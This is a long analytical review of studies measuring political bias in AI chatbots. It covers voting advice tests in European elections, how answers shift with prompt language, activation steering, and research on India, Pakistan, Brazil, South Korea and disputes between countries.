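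ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match for half of the centre-right Tisza profiles. DK is a left-wing party that, according to polls, had no significant chance of clearing the 5% threshold for seats. A simpler explanation than a left-wing lean is that the chatbots were describing the opposition as it was before 2024, when DK was one of its main parties. They also kept mentioning Momentum, another opposition party from that period, which did not run in 2026. A left-wing lean would not explain why ChatGPT did not match the Fidesz profile with a left-wing party, or why Gemini recognised Fidesz ten times out of ten.

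The percentage matches suggest that the two chatbots failed in different ways. In the preliminary results, ChatGPT gave Fidesz and DK a score in 90% of replies and never gave Tisza one. Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT scored Tisza in 2% of replies in the full study. Gemini gave Tisza a score in 90% of replies, so it must have had some information about the party, but when asked for advice it put Tisza first for only one of the ten Tisza profiles. It may have learned that Tisza was an important party without learning much about its policies.

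The chatbots often gave no score to the Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP), a small satirical party, even though it had run in national elections since 2018 and had a national list in 2026. ChatGPT scored it in only 5% of replies and Gemini in 40%. The scores also varied between replies, whereas a voting advice application would compute the same score for the same profile each time. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist party MSZP at 25–35% in one reply and 60–70% in another.

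Chatbots showed little sign of general hostility to Tisza in another Hungarian test. The European Digital Media Observatory asked four chatbots about claims from the Fidesz and Tisza campaigns. Copilot accepted none of Fidesz's inaccurate claims but made errors in five replies about Tisza's. Grok, by contrast, repeated false or misleading elements in five of eight replies about Fidesz's claims and made one mistake about Tisza's.

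Being new does not always hurt a party's chances of being recommended. In Danish tests in February and March 2026, chatbots recommended the Moderates too often, while some never put the Denmark Democrats first. Both parties first ran in 2022. Some chatbots also never put Venstre or the Conservatives first, although both are more than a century old. According to the University of Copenhagen, the researchers gave the models no background information, so the recommendations came from what the models had learned in training. All four parties had received years of coverage by the time of the tests.

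The skew in both Denmark and the Netherlands may arise because a model sorts a voter into a broad camp and then names the party it most associates with that camp. In Denmark these would be the Red–Green Alliance for the left, the Moderates for the centre and Liberal Alliance for the free-market right. This is a guess based on the pattern of results. Researchers could test it by giving a model the parties' positions under invented names. If the skew disappeared, the parties' reputations would be the likely cause.

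### What counts as a recommendation

The Spanish audit has no correct answers to check the chatbots' recommendations against. A user whose main concern is housing may want rent controls or faster building permits, and the question does not specify which. The counts therefore show which parties a chatbot connects with an issue, but not how often its advice is wrong.

In January 2026, chatbots recommended Spain's governing Socialists (PSOE) most often in all four languages and on all five platforms. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya reports that the conservative People's Party (PP) had a mention rate of 96.3% but a recommendation score of 28.2, far behind PSOE. Vox also appeared often, but its share of explicit recommendations was always below 6%.

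The same team repeated the test in November, before the general election of 29 November 2026. They put 61 questions to six assistants in four languages, a total of 1,464 queries, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). Claude and two Google search tools replaced Copilot and Perplexity. Grok chose a party in 40.6% of cases, slightly more than in January, but ChatGPT's rate fell from 43% to 14.3%. Claude and Gemini chose one less than 1% of the time.

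Only 149 replies chose a party. They contained 280 recommendations, because some named several:

| | Share of recommendations, November 2026 | Share of the vote, 2023 election |
|---|---|---|
| PSOE | 23.6% | 32% |
| Sumar | 16.1% | 12% |
| PP | 15.7% | 33% |
| Vox | 10.4% | 12% |

The chatbots recommended the PP far less often than its vote share in the previous election, but they did not favour PSOE by this measure. Measured against an equal share of recommendations for every party, they favoured PSOE most. Neither standard is clearly right. Using vote share assumes that popularity is a reason to recommend a party, and using equal shares treats a party with 1% support like one with 30%.

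Ferran Lalueza, one of the researchers, saw a "clear progressive bias" in January and more recognition for the PP and Vox in November. Part of this change comes from which chatbot was willing to answer. Each assistant received 244 queries. ChatGPT chose a party about 105 times in January and about 35 times in November, while Grok went from about 87 to about 99. ChatGPT picked the Socialists (PSOE) nearly half the time, whereas Grok picked PSOE and the PP about 20% of the time each. When ChatGPT answers less often, the average moves to the right even if neither chatbot changes its preferences. Lalueza considers Grok's larger role significant but not the only cause.

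ChatGPT may still have influenced users despite its lower rate. In another 20% of its replies in November, it suggested several parties depending on the user's priorities. In Hungary, Liberties found that the chatbots sometimes declined to recommend a party but then gave a detailed analysis that pointed to one.

The prompt also affects whether a chatbot refuses. In the Dutch municipal test, the five chatbots withheld advice in 7% of requests, so if each received the same number of requests, none can have refused more than 35% of them (5 × 7%). Two months earlier in Spain, Gemini refused over 90% of the time. But it recommended Fidesz outright when a user listed a full set of matching views. A detailed profile may make the request look like a comparison task instead of a request for the model's opinion, and so avoid triggering its rules against taking sides.

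After the authority's first report, the Dutch interior ministry began talks with the large chatbot providers, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). The follow-up test, published in March, still found that chatbots gave voting advice in 93% of cases.

### When the prompt describes no voter

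Political lean is easier to see in earlier tests that didn't give the model a voter's views to match. In *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024), Haman and Školník studied how ChatGPT and Gemini rated national parties in the 27 EU countries before the European elections. In Italy, the Green and Left Alliance received an average recommendation score of 7.0 and the centrist Azione 6.6. Giorgia Meloni's Fratelli d'Italia, the largest party in the country, received 4.4, which suggests that fame alone doesn't explain the scores.

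A simple left-right explanation fits the Irish scores less well. The Green Party scored highest with 8.2, but the centre-right Fine Gael followed with 7.4, ahead of the left-wing Sinn Féin with 6.2. A preference for green and established pro-European parties would explain this order better than a preference for the left.

*LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) simulated elections between a left-wing and a right-wing candidate in several countries. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large mostly chose the left-wing candidate, though Mistral had no clear preference in Italy, Poland and Belgium. The study counted a result as a tie unless the most common answer was significantly more frequent than each alternative, so a tie does not rule out a weak preference. Only GPT-4o and Claude sometimes refused to answer, at rates that varied by country.

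These results match those from the questionnaires, which also measure the model's own preference. But a test with only two candidates cannot detect what went wrong in the Netherlands. A chatbot that recommended the far right to half of all voters and the green left to the other half would look balanced, and the test includes no small or local parties, so it cannot show whether a chatbot overlooks them.

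### Web search

A chatbot that searches the web before answering can learn about parties newer than its training data, but its advice then depends on the pages it finds. In the Spanish test of January 2026, the assistants cited Wikipedia 958 times, the newspaper *El País* 620 times and the public broadcaster RTVE 505 times, as well as the parties' own websites. ChatGPT and Grok, which recommended parties most often, accounted for most of these citations. Search would help much more with a party like Tisza, which had plenty of recent news coverage, than with a local party that has a small website and an occasional mention in a regional paper.

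Campaigns can also publish material to influence chatbots' answers. Digital Trends, citing the *New York Times*, describes Dustin Lloyd, a Missouri candidate whose priorities hardly appeared in chatbots' answers about him. After he published a question-and-answer page on his website, the answers began to include his policy goals. Here search made the answers more complete, but the same method would also work for a party that misrepresents its record.

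*Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (2024) tested the effect of added information on national parties in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, chosen by their popularity in opinion polls. It therefore provides little evidence about small parties, which need added information most. A more useful test would give a chatbot the same profiles of new, small and local parties with search switched on and then off. If Tisza's hit rate rose to that of Fidesz with search on, missing information would be the main cause of its low rate. If it stayed low, the cause would more likely be how the model compares the user's views with the parties'.

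## The same question asked in different languages

Mistral Large's very different votes in German and Romansh on the same Swiss proposals might suggest that the model has different politics in different languages. But at least five things can change along with the prompt language, and some of them have nothing to do with politics:

| What may change | How it could shift the score | How researchers can test for it |
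|---|---|---|
| Wording | A translated statement is stronger or milder than the original | Use official multilingual texts or several independent translations, and reword the original |
| Assumed country | The model guesses where the user lives and answers for that country | Name the same country in every language |
| Skill in the language | The model misunderstands statements and answers without a pattern | Have the model translate a text into the language and back |
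| Refusal rules | The model declines more questions in one language than in another | Report refusals separately and compare only questions that the model answered in both |
| Available texts | The model has learned different facts and arguments from what people write in each language | Train the same model on different texts |

Outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial model, so they tend to attribute to its training texts whatever the other four factors do not explain, though few studies rule out all four.

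Models guess a user's country from the language of the request. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour". They didn't say whose enemy or neighbour they meant, so the models had to guess who was asking. All eight, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, sometimes chose Arabic when asked in Hebrew and Lao when asked in Thai. They also chose Russian when asked in Ukrainian, but that could be a default, because Russian was the most common choice overall.

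Refusal rates can differ between languages even more than answers do. Urman and Makhortykh asked chatbots about politicians in several languages and found that Google's Bard refused 90% of the questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, compared with 19% in English. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, so these figures are out of date, but uneven refusals remain a problem for researchers. Excluding Bard's refusals would have meant comparing a tenth of the Russian questions with about four fifths of the English ones, and the questions Bard answered in Russian were probably the least sensitive.

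### Thirty-three languages and fifty nationalities

In *Navigating the Political Compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) compared the effect of the test's language with that of a stated nationality. They gave the Political Compass Test to 15 models, from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, in the 33 official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. They also gave it in English with an opening such as "As a French citizen", and in each country's language with the nationality added.

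The researchers first had each model translate an English text into each language and back, and dropped the language if the meaning changed. Even the best models completed the test in only 28 of the 33 languages, and Mistral 7B completed it in 14.

Helwe and colleagues measured how far each model's individual results were from its average position on the test's two axes. The average distance was 3.15 points across languages and 1.24 across nationalities. Translation errors and a model's limited skill in a language can inflate the first figure but not the second, because the nationality prompts were all in English. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to everything, which Helwe and colleagues suspect was due to the translation.

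The models also scored closer to the centre when the language varied. They averaged −3.1 on the economic axis and −3.2 on the social axis when the nationality varied and the prompts were in English, but −1.2 and −1.9 across languages. Answers without a pattern tend to score near the centre on this test, so part of the shift may be due to poor comprehension rather than moderation.

A better comparison keeps the nationality fixed, for example by telling the model in both English and French that it is Canadian. Changing the language then produced a significant shift (p < 0.01) in 19 of 30 tests (two per model). Adding a nationality without changing the language produced a significant shift in 11. The country a model assumes therefore can't explain the whole effect of language, although translation and the model's skill in each language still might.

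Small models varied slightly less between languages than large ones from the same family. The average distance was 2.9 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 and 3.5 for the largest. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested seven open models in 14 languages, mostly found the reverse. Its larger models were further towards the libertarian left and more consistent across languages. Results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse were scattered over several quadrants, while those for the 32-billion version were tightly clustered in nearly every language.

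The choice of languages may explain the disagreement. A small model that answers almost at random in every language scores near the centre in all of them. A larger model leans clearly in the languages it handles well but not in the others, so its scores differ more between languages if the test includes many that it handles poorly. If it handles all the languages well, the differences should shrink.

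### Translation and rewording

Both studies leave open whether a shift comes from the language or from the particular sentences. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French and varied the sentences separately. They used the test's official translations, then new machine translations from English, and finally reworded versions in all three languages, which they made by translating each statement into German and back. The table shows how much further right (+) or left (−) each model scored on the economic axis than in English:

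| | Spanish, official | Spanish, machine | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, machine | French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +4.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −1.5 |

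The same language can move different models in opposite directions. Asking in French moved GPT-3.5 to the right by nearly a quarter of the scale, but moved its successors GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to the left.

The official translations do not explain most of the shifts. Before looking at any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the official Spanish version for changes in meaning and flagged ten of the 62 statements. Leaving these out did not reverse any of the robust shifts, and machine translations gave very similar results to the official ones.

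Rewording made more difference, mainly because it changed the English scores. The reworded English statements moved four of the five models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis, as much as most of the shifts between languages. Qwen had the same economic score in English and Spanish with the official versions, but was 1.5 points further left in Spanish after the rewording. Much of that gap probably comes from a few English sentences, but researchers using only one English version would have attributed it to the language.

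Some shifts appeared with all three versions. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were consistently about 2 points more libertarian in French than in English. A different questionnaire, the Political Coordinates Test from the website IDRlabs, also produced differences between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction.

These shifts are large enough to change how models compare with each other. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five switched order between English and one of the other languages. Some of these models were almost tied in English, so their order there meant little. But on the economic axis in Spanish, all four switches came from Mistral Large, which was the furthest right of the five models in English and the furthest left in Spanish. A statement such as "Mistral is to the right of GPT-4o" therefore describes only the models' answers in English, on one version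 of the test.

### Steering the languages closer together

Developers could try to remove unwanted differences between languages. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested a method for doing this on two open models with 7 billion parameters, from Mistral and DeepSeek. They also measured several commercial models, continuing the work of *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025). They describe their test statements as human-translated, but the statements come from Helwe and colleagues, who used Google Translate.

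The method changes the model's activations, the numbers that represent a text inside the model, while it writes an answer. Using pairs of opposing political statements, Nadeem and colleagues looked for a direction in which the activations for slanted and neutral answers differ. The same political idea can produce different activations in Urdu and in English. They therefore rotated each language's activations to match the English ones before they computed a common direction *v*. At each step, the activations *h* become

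*h*′ = *h* − *γv*, with *γ* = *γ*max(1 − *u*)

where *u* is 0 if the model is certain of the next word and 1 if it considers all words equally likely. Confident answers thus get the strongest correction. (In the formula, *v* has to point from neutral to slanted. The paper defines it the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

Nadeem and colleagues report an average score for each of 32 languages, apparently for the DeepSeek model. They interpret negative values as left-wing or libertarian and positive ones as right-wing or authoritarian:

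| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | +2.62 | +0.90 |
| Xhosa | +2.02 | +0.73 |
| Thai | +1.36 | +0.46 |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| German | −0.71 | −0.24 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |

The method reduced the gap between Zulu and Portuguese from 5.1 points to 1.7, but it shrank nearly every score to about a third of its original size and left the languages in almost the same order. Making the model's answers milder in every language would have had the same effect, so the scores give little evidence that the method corrected anything specific to Zulu or Portuguese.

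The original scores are also a doubtful measure of ideology. Before steering, the model scored reliably above zero in only six languages: Amharic, Thai, Zulu, Xhosa, Tsonga and Northern Sotho. A small DeepSeek model has probably seen little text in most of these. Agreement is scored as positive and disagreement as negative, and Nadeem and colleagues do not mention reversing the sign for left-wing statements. If they did not reverse it, the Zulu score may show only that the model agreed with statements more often in Zulu. Their earlier *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) cites a finding of stronger authoritarian tendencies in languages with little training text, and the same doubt could apply to that finding.

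### The society or its texts

Walker and Timoneda (2025) found that GPT models gave more conservative answers in the languages of conservative societies and more liberal answers in the languages of liberal societies. According to Gorovaia and colleagues, Walker and Timoneda attribute this to both the training data and the filtering of answers. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) likewise found that the same model judged political figures differently across the six official languages of the United Nations.

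Such results do not necessarily show that a model mirrors the people who speak the language, although they are often read that way. A model learns from texts, which can differ from what the population thinks. Journalists and academics write far more than farmers do, and a state that controls the press can fill the texts in a language with its own position. Spanish speakers in Argentina and Spain also have different political systems, so a model cannot mirror both groups when its only information about the user is that the question is in Spanish.

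The war in Ukraine is a sharper test because opinions on it differ so much between countries. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements in 112 languages in September 2026. Ten were pro-Russian, such as the statement that Russia's ties to Crimea give it a legitimate claim to the territory, and ten were matching pro-Ukrainian statements. A language's balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to +100.

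The average balance was on Ukraine's side in every language, ranging from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, which people speak in the Central African Republic. It was −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared this with other data:

| Comparison | Countries | Correlation with a more pro-Russian balance |
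|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.57 |
| Not supporting Ukraine in UN votes | 183 | 0.38 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.71 |

These correlations fit the idea that models mirror societies, but the Russian result does not fit well. Russian scored −45, only 3 points from the average country's −48. If the models reflected Russian public opinion or the Russian state, Russian should have been among the most pro-Russian languages. A better explanation is that the models reflect the texts written in Russian, which come from people in many countries, including Ukrainians and exiled Russian journalists. This is still a guess, because nobody has traced these answers to particular texts.

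Differences in how well models understand each language could produce part of the geographical pattern. A model that does not understand the statements will agree about equally with both sides, so its balance will be near zero and the language will look more pro-Russian than most. Sango, which has few written texts, has the balance closest to zero. Many African and Asian countries with less widely written languages also abstained in the UN votes, so poor comprehension would create a correlation with those votes without any political cause. Chupilkin checked the translations automatically, but nobody validated them independently.

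Poor comprehension cannot explain all the differences. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia had the most pro-Ukrainian balances after Ukraine, although their languages have far less text than Russian or Mandarin. Either the texts in these languages must treat the war differently, or the model must adapt its answers to the user's likely background. A model asked in Latvian may answer as if the user were Latvian, much as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment adapted to self-declared conservatives. Asking in English but adding "I live in Latvia" would show how much of the difference comes from this adaptation.

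The language also affects longer answers. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave a model the same document from a Ukrainian civil society group with equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian. The analyses reached different conclusions. Gorovaia and colleagues summarise one as delegitimising the document and the other as legitimising it. The model had the full document both times, so the difference came from interpretation, not from access to the contents. The study used only one document, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

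Training a model on more text in a language doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the views of that language's speakers. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared open models on disputed claims about Russia and Ukraine, including Lapa, a model adapted to Ukrainian. On ten questions phrased for experts, Lapa supported the Ukrainian position less than the average model did, by about 10 points per question in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 19 in Russian. A model adapted to Russian supported the Ukrainian position more than average. Each of these results comes from a single model.

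### Models that hardly change with the language

Not every study finds large differences. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* found no significant overall difference between models' answers in English and their answers in German, French, Spanish or Italian. It tested 15 models on Ceron and colleagues' set of voting-advice statements, but only six, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, answered consistently enough to compare. Those six did differ significantly between languages on a few single issues. For example, they supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian.

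GPT-3.5's stability here seems to conflict with its jump of nearly 5 points in French on the Political Compass Test. Much of the difference is probably due to method. The 2025 study combined many wordings of each statement, as Ceron and colleagues had done, which partly cancels out the oddities of any single wording. Levy Yeyati and colleagues scored each version of the test separately.

The same study then tested whether a model stores separate opinions for each language. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and the small Phi-3.5 to prefer either left-wing or right-wing answers, using only sentences from English manifestos. The answers in all five languages moved by nearly the same amount, whereas only the English answers should have changed if each language had its own opinions. This is good evidence that these models share political opinions between languages, but all five languages are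 Western European and have plenty of training text, so the finding may not apply to Zulu, Ukrainian or Russian.

Some newer models have also been stable in particular comparisons. GPT-5.2's scores in English and Spanish differed by only 0.1 points on the economic axis and 0.6 on the social axis with the official questionnaires, and GPT-5.4 voted almost identically in all four languages on the Swiss proposals. However, a model's stability can depend on the prompt. Qwen-2.5 showed a robust shift on the Political Compass Test only when Levy Yeyati and colleagues told it to answer as a supporter of an Argentine political movement, such as Peronism.

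Whether a study finds a difference also depends on what it measures. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested how models treat pairs of countries, such as the United States and China, and found only marginal differences when the prompts were in Russian, French or Chinese. The models Chupilkin tested favoured Ukraine on average in all 112 languages, so he would have found no difference if he had recorded only which side they favoured. He found a gap of 26 points between Ukrainian and Russian because he measured how strongly they favoured it.

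The Political Compass results are similar. In the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were in the left-libertarian quadrant, and the exception was GPT-3.5 in French. For widely used languages, changing the language usually strengthens or weakens a lean without reversing it. A reversal in a language that the model handles poorly more likely reflects poor comprehension than a political position.

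None of this is a reason to treat the English score as the model's true position and the others as distortions. People who ask in French get the French answers, whatever causes them, and can't easily tell that people who ask in English get different ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that regulators and researchers also concentrate on English, which gives developers less reason to check other languages.

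## Measurements in India, Pakistan, Brazil and other countries outside Europe

Most studies that test models in different languages don't compare the answers with parties' positions, so a model's score in Urdu or Korean doesn't show which Pakistani or Korean party it favours. A few researchers have tested models on politics outside Europe and North America. Their methods differ a lot from those used in European studies, and some of their results have simpler explanations than a political lean.

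### India

Religion, caste and region divide Indian parties more than economic policy does. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) is Hindu nationalist, while its main national rival, the Indian National Congress, defends a secular state. Many other parties represent a single state or a group of castes. The Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), has its base in Kerala.

In *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the name of a party or leader. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Mistral Large and Mistral Medium which sentence was more logically plausible. Half of the 880 prompts use ordinary descriptions and half use extreme ones, such as "systemic embezzlement". Both halves contain positive and negative statements about Indian and American politics. Each model answered every prompt three times,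 and the order of the names varied.

In the American results, the models clearly preferred the Democrats, choosing them for positive statements 600 times and the Republicans 48 times. For negative statements, they chose the Democrats 43 times and the Republicans 580 times. In India, the BJP received the most positive choices and also the most negative ones. Choices for Prime Minister Narendra Modi were split about evenly between positive and negative, while those for his BJP predecessor Atal Bihari Vajpayee were positive in over 70% of cases and those for two leaders named Gandhi were mostly negative. If anything, the results for leaders favour the BJP over Congress, which is unexpected from models that favour the left in Europe.

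A party can be chosen often because the model likes it or because the model has heard of it. These can be separated with two numbers. Let *p* be the share of positive statements for which the model picks a party over its rival, and *n* the same share for negative statements:

lean = *p* − *n*

prominence = *p* + *n* − 1

For the Democrats, *p* is 600/648 = 0.93 and *n* is 43/623 = 0.07, so the lean is 0.86 and the prominence is zero. If a model picked the BJP for 80% of both kinds of statement, the lean would be zero and the prominence 0.6. The Indian party results look more like this second case. Kumar and colleagues also consider prominence the likely reason, but they compare counts. A party that appears in more prompts would lead both counts even if its prominence were zero.

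A model's answer to the question about plausibility may also reflect historical facts. The models associated Congress with "rigging elections", and in 1975 an Indian court convicted the Congress prime minister Indira Gandhi of electoral malpractice. The American leaders include Richard Nixon, a Republican, and none of the three named Democrats had a comparable scandal. Because of Watergate, a model with no political preference could choose the Republican more often for a statement about corruption.

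Kumar and colleagues report "bias rates" of 92–100% for all six models, but they apparently count every consistent choice between the two names as biased, so a model that always answers scores close to 100% whichever party it picks. They also treat an exact 50/50 split between positive and negative associations as a sign of systematic bias. Judging by the reported rates, half the prompts were probably positive and half negative, in which case any model that answers them all will produce that split. The rate was higher on ordinary prompts (98.3%) than on extreme ones (96.8%), probably because models declined a few of the worst accusations. The comparison between parties is more informative than any of these rates, though all the prompts were in English, which most Indian voters do not use to discuss politics.

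### Pakistan

Pakistani parties draw support from different provinces and language groups. The Pakistan Muslim League (Nawaz) is strongest in Punjab, the Pakistan People's Party in Sindh, and Imran Khan's PTI in the Pashtun north-west. The parties also disagree about the power of the army. Many candidates win votes through family ties and local patronage.

*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the Political Compass Test rather than comparing them with any of these parties. Native speakers translated the test into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. A classifier (a smaller model that sorts texts into categories) labelled each reply from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the researchers entered the labels on the test's website. They conclude that models mostly lean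 to the liberal left but give more authoritarian answers in regional languages.

Their own scores do not support the first conclusion. Only 15 of the 65 model-language combinations are in the left-libertarian quadrant. All the economic scores are between −2.6 and +2.9, and Debevc and colleagues found that random answers to this test have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so no single economic score is far enough from zero to rule out chance.

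The paper's results for individual languages are also inconsistent. GPT-4-turbo's economic score in Balochi is +2.88 in one table and −2.38 in another. The main text describes a shift towards the authoritarian right in Urdu, but an appendix describes answers in Urdu as more liberal and those in Pashto and Balochi as conservative. The classifier's confidence statistics for GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek in Balochi are identical to the third decimal, which looks like a copying error.

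The classifier is another weakness. For the four models with published confidence figures, its confidence was low for 12 to 38 of the 62 replies in each Pakistani language. If it handles Balochi poorly, its errors will be mistaken for the model's political lean. The researchers measure bias as the distance from the centre of the test, √(*x*² + *y*²), where *x* is the economic score and *y* the social score. They report that Urdu-adapted versions of several models were closer to the centre and so less biased. But random answers also score near the centre on average, so the adapted models may just have been less coherent.

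In a second experiment, four models wrote headlines for and against positions on 11 subjects, including blasphemy laws and the choice between one national language and several regional ones. These subjects suit Pakistan much better than the compass statements. But opposing the blasphemy laws doesn't put a model close to any large Pakistani party, because none of them campaigns to abolish the laws. Comparing a model's answers on language policy, federalism and the army with the parties' positions would show more about how close it is to each party.

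### Brazil

Brazilians are split by region, income and religion between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party and the supporters of his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro. Lula is strongest in the poorer north-east, while Bolsonaro is strongest in the south and among evangelical Christians. Congress also has many parties with no firm ideology, which trade their support for posts and local spending.

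In *More Human than Human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2024) published one of the first tests on Brazilian politics. They gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test many times with the questions in random order, first without a persona and then asking it to answer as a supporter of Lula or Bolsonaro. Its answers without a persona were closer to those it gave as a Lula supporter than to those it gave as a Bolsonaro supporter.

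The study is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has long since replaced the model. It also compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave when posing as a supporter of Lula or Bolsonaro, rather than with the answers of real voters. If the model exaggerated the views of Bolsonaro's supporters more than those of Lula's, its ordinary answers would look closer to Lula's side than they were. With only two personas, the test also cannot place the model relative to the parties in between, which hold many of the seats in Congress.

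### South Korea

South Korean conservatives and progressives disagree about North Korea, but where voters live matters almost as much to how they vote as their views do. In the 2022 presidential election, 72% of voters in North Gyeongsang chose the conservative candidate, while 86% in South Jeolla chose the progressive. Young men and women have also moved apart politically. The main conservative party has changed its name several times since 2012, which makes it harder for a model to connect the party's names with its positions.

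*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) simulated voters instead of asking models for their own opinions. Kang drew 5,000 profiles from census data and used surveys to give each a political orientation, making 48% of them moderates. A model then received each profile in Korean, along with the candidates and the political situation, and voted as that person. Kang compared the totals with the actual results of six elections from 2017 to 2025. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small DeepSeek model, and EXAONE 4.0 from the Korean company LG.

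With a plain prompt, 97% of the simulated moderates voted for progressive candidates. Real moderates cannot have voted this way, because the conservatives won in 2022. Kang reduced the share to 59% by telling the model, among other things, that moderates had voted for both sides and were about equally likely to choose either. This instruction nearly gives the model the answer, so the corrected simulations show less about the model's own lean than the first result does.

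The models also erred in different directions. In the 2025 presidential election, Qwen3 overestimated the progressive Lee Jae-myung's vote share by 11.8 percentage points, while EXAONE erred by 17.2 points towards the conservatives. But Kang had left out a third candidate, who won 8.3%. Lee won 49.4% of the vote and his conservative opponent 41.2%, so Lee's share of the votes for those two was 54.5%. Qwen3's estimate of 61.3% is 6.8 points above that share. EXAONE's error grows to about 22 points if Kang calculated it the same way.

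It would be premature to call EXAONE a conservative model. It correctly predicted a progressive victory in the 2020 parliamentary election, and it was the most accurate model in the 2022 elections for mayors and governors, which the conservatives won:

| | Regions won by the progressive Democratic Party | Regions won by the conservative People Power Party | Correct winners out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
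| EXAONE 4.0 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 3 | 8 |
| Real result | 5 | 12 | |

Predicting a conservative victory everywhere would have got 12 winners right, so DeepSeek did hardly better than a fixed guess. EXAONE did somewhat better, perhaps because its developers trained it on much more Korean text. It was the only Korean model, so it is impossible to tell whether its result is typical of models built in the country.

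The form of the ballot also affected the direction of the error. Qwen3 overestimated the progressive candidate in 2025 but underestimated the Democratic Party by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the two parliamentary elections, where the voters chose between labels such as "the Democratic Party candidate" instead of names. A fixed progressive lean would not produce this reversal.

Smaller candidates fared worst. In 2017, the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4% of the vote, but Qwen3 gave him 0.9%. Kang examined the short explanations that the models gave for their votes. EXAONE mentioned Ahn in 0.7% of them and Qwen3 in 10.6%, but only 7.4% of Qwen3's mentions led to a vote for him. Kang describes EXAONE's problem as a failure to notice the candidate and Qwen3's as a bias in the decision. Qwen3 seems to have both problems, because even if every explanation that mentioned Ahn had led to a vote for him, he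 would have received only about half of his real share.

Rewriting the description of the election raised Ahn's share from 0.9% to 18.8% without any change to the model. Qwen3 could therefore produce Ahn voters, and a firm bias against centrists probably does not explain their absence. The result resembles the Dutch and Hungarian voting advice, in which chatbots overlooked whole parties.

### Disputes between countries

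In several of these countries, relations with a neighbour are a domestic political issue. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge the same act differently depending on which country commits it. They wrote 61 scenarios, all set in the future, about war crimes, aggression and other violations of international law. One version of a scenario might have India bomb an apartment building and kill Pakistani civilians, while the other swaps the two countries. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the victim.

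Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair. It gave 0 to 3 points for differences in each of wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, for a total of 0 to 15. The seven models tested were Gemma 4, two sizes of GPT-OSS, Mistral Small 3.2, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. As controls, Abboud and colleagues used invented countries and pairs such as France and Germany.

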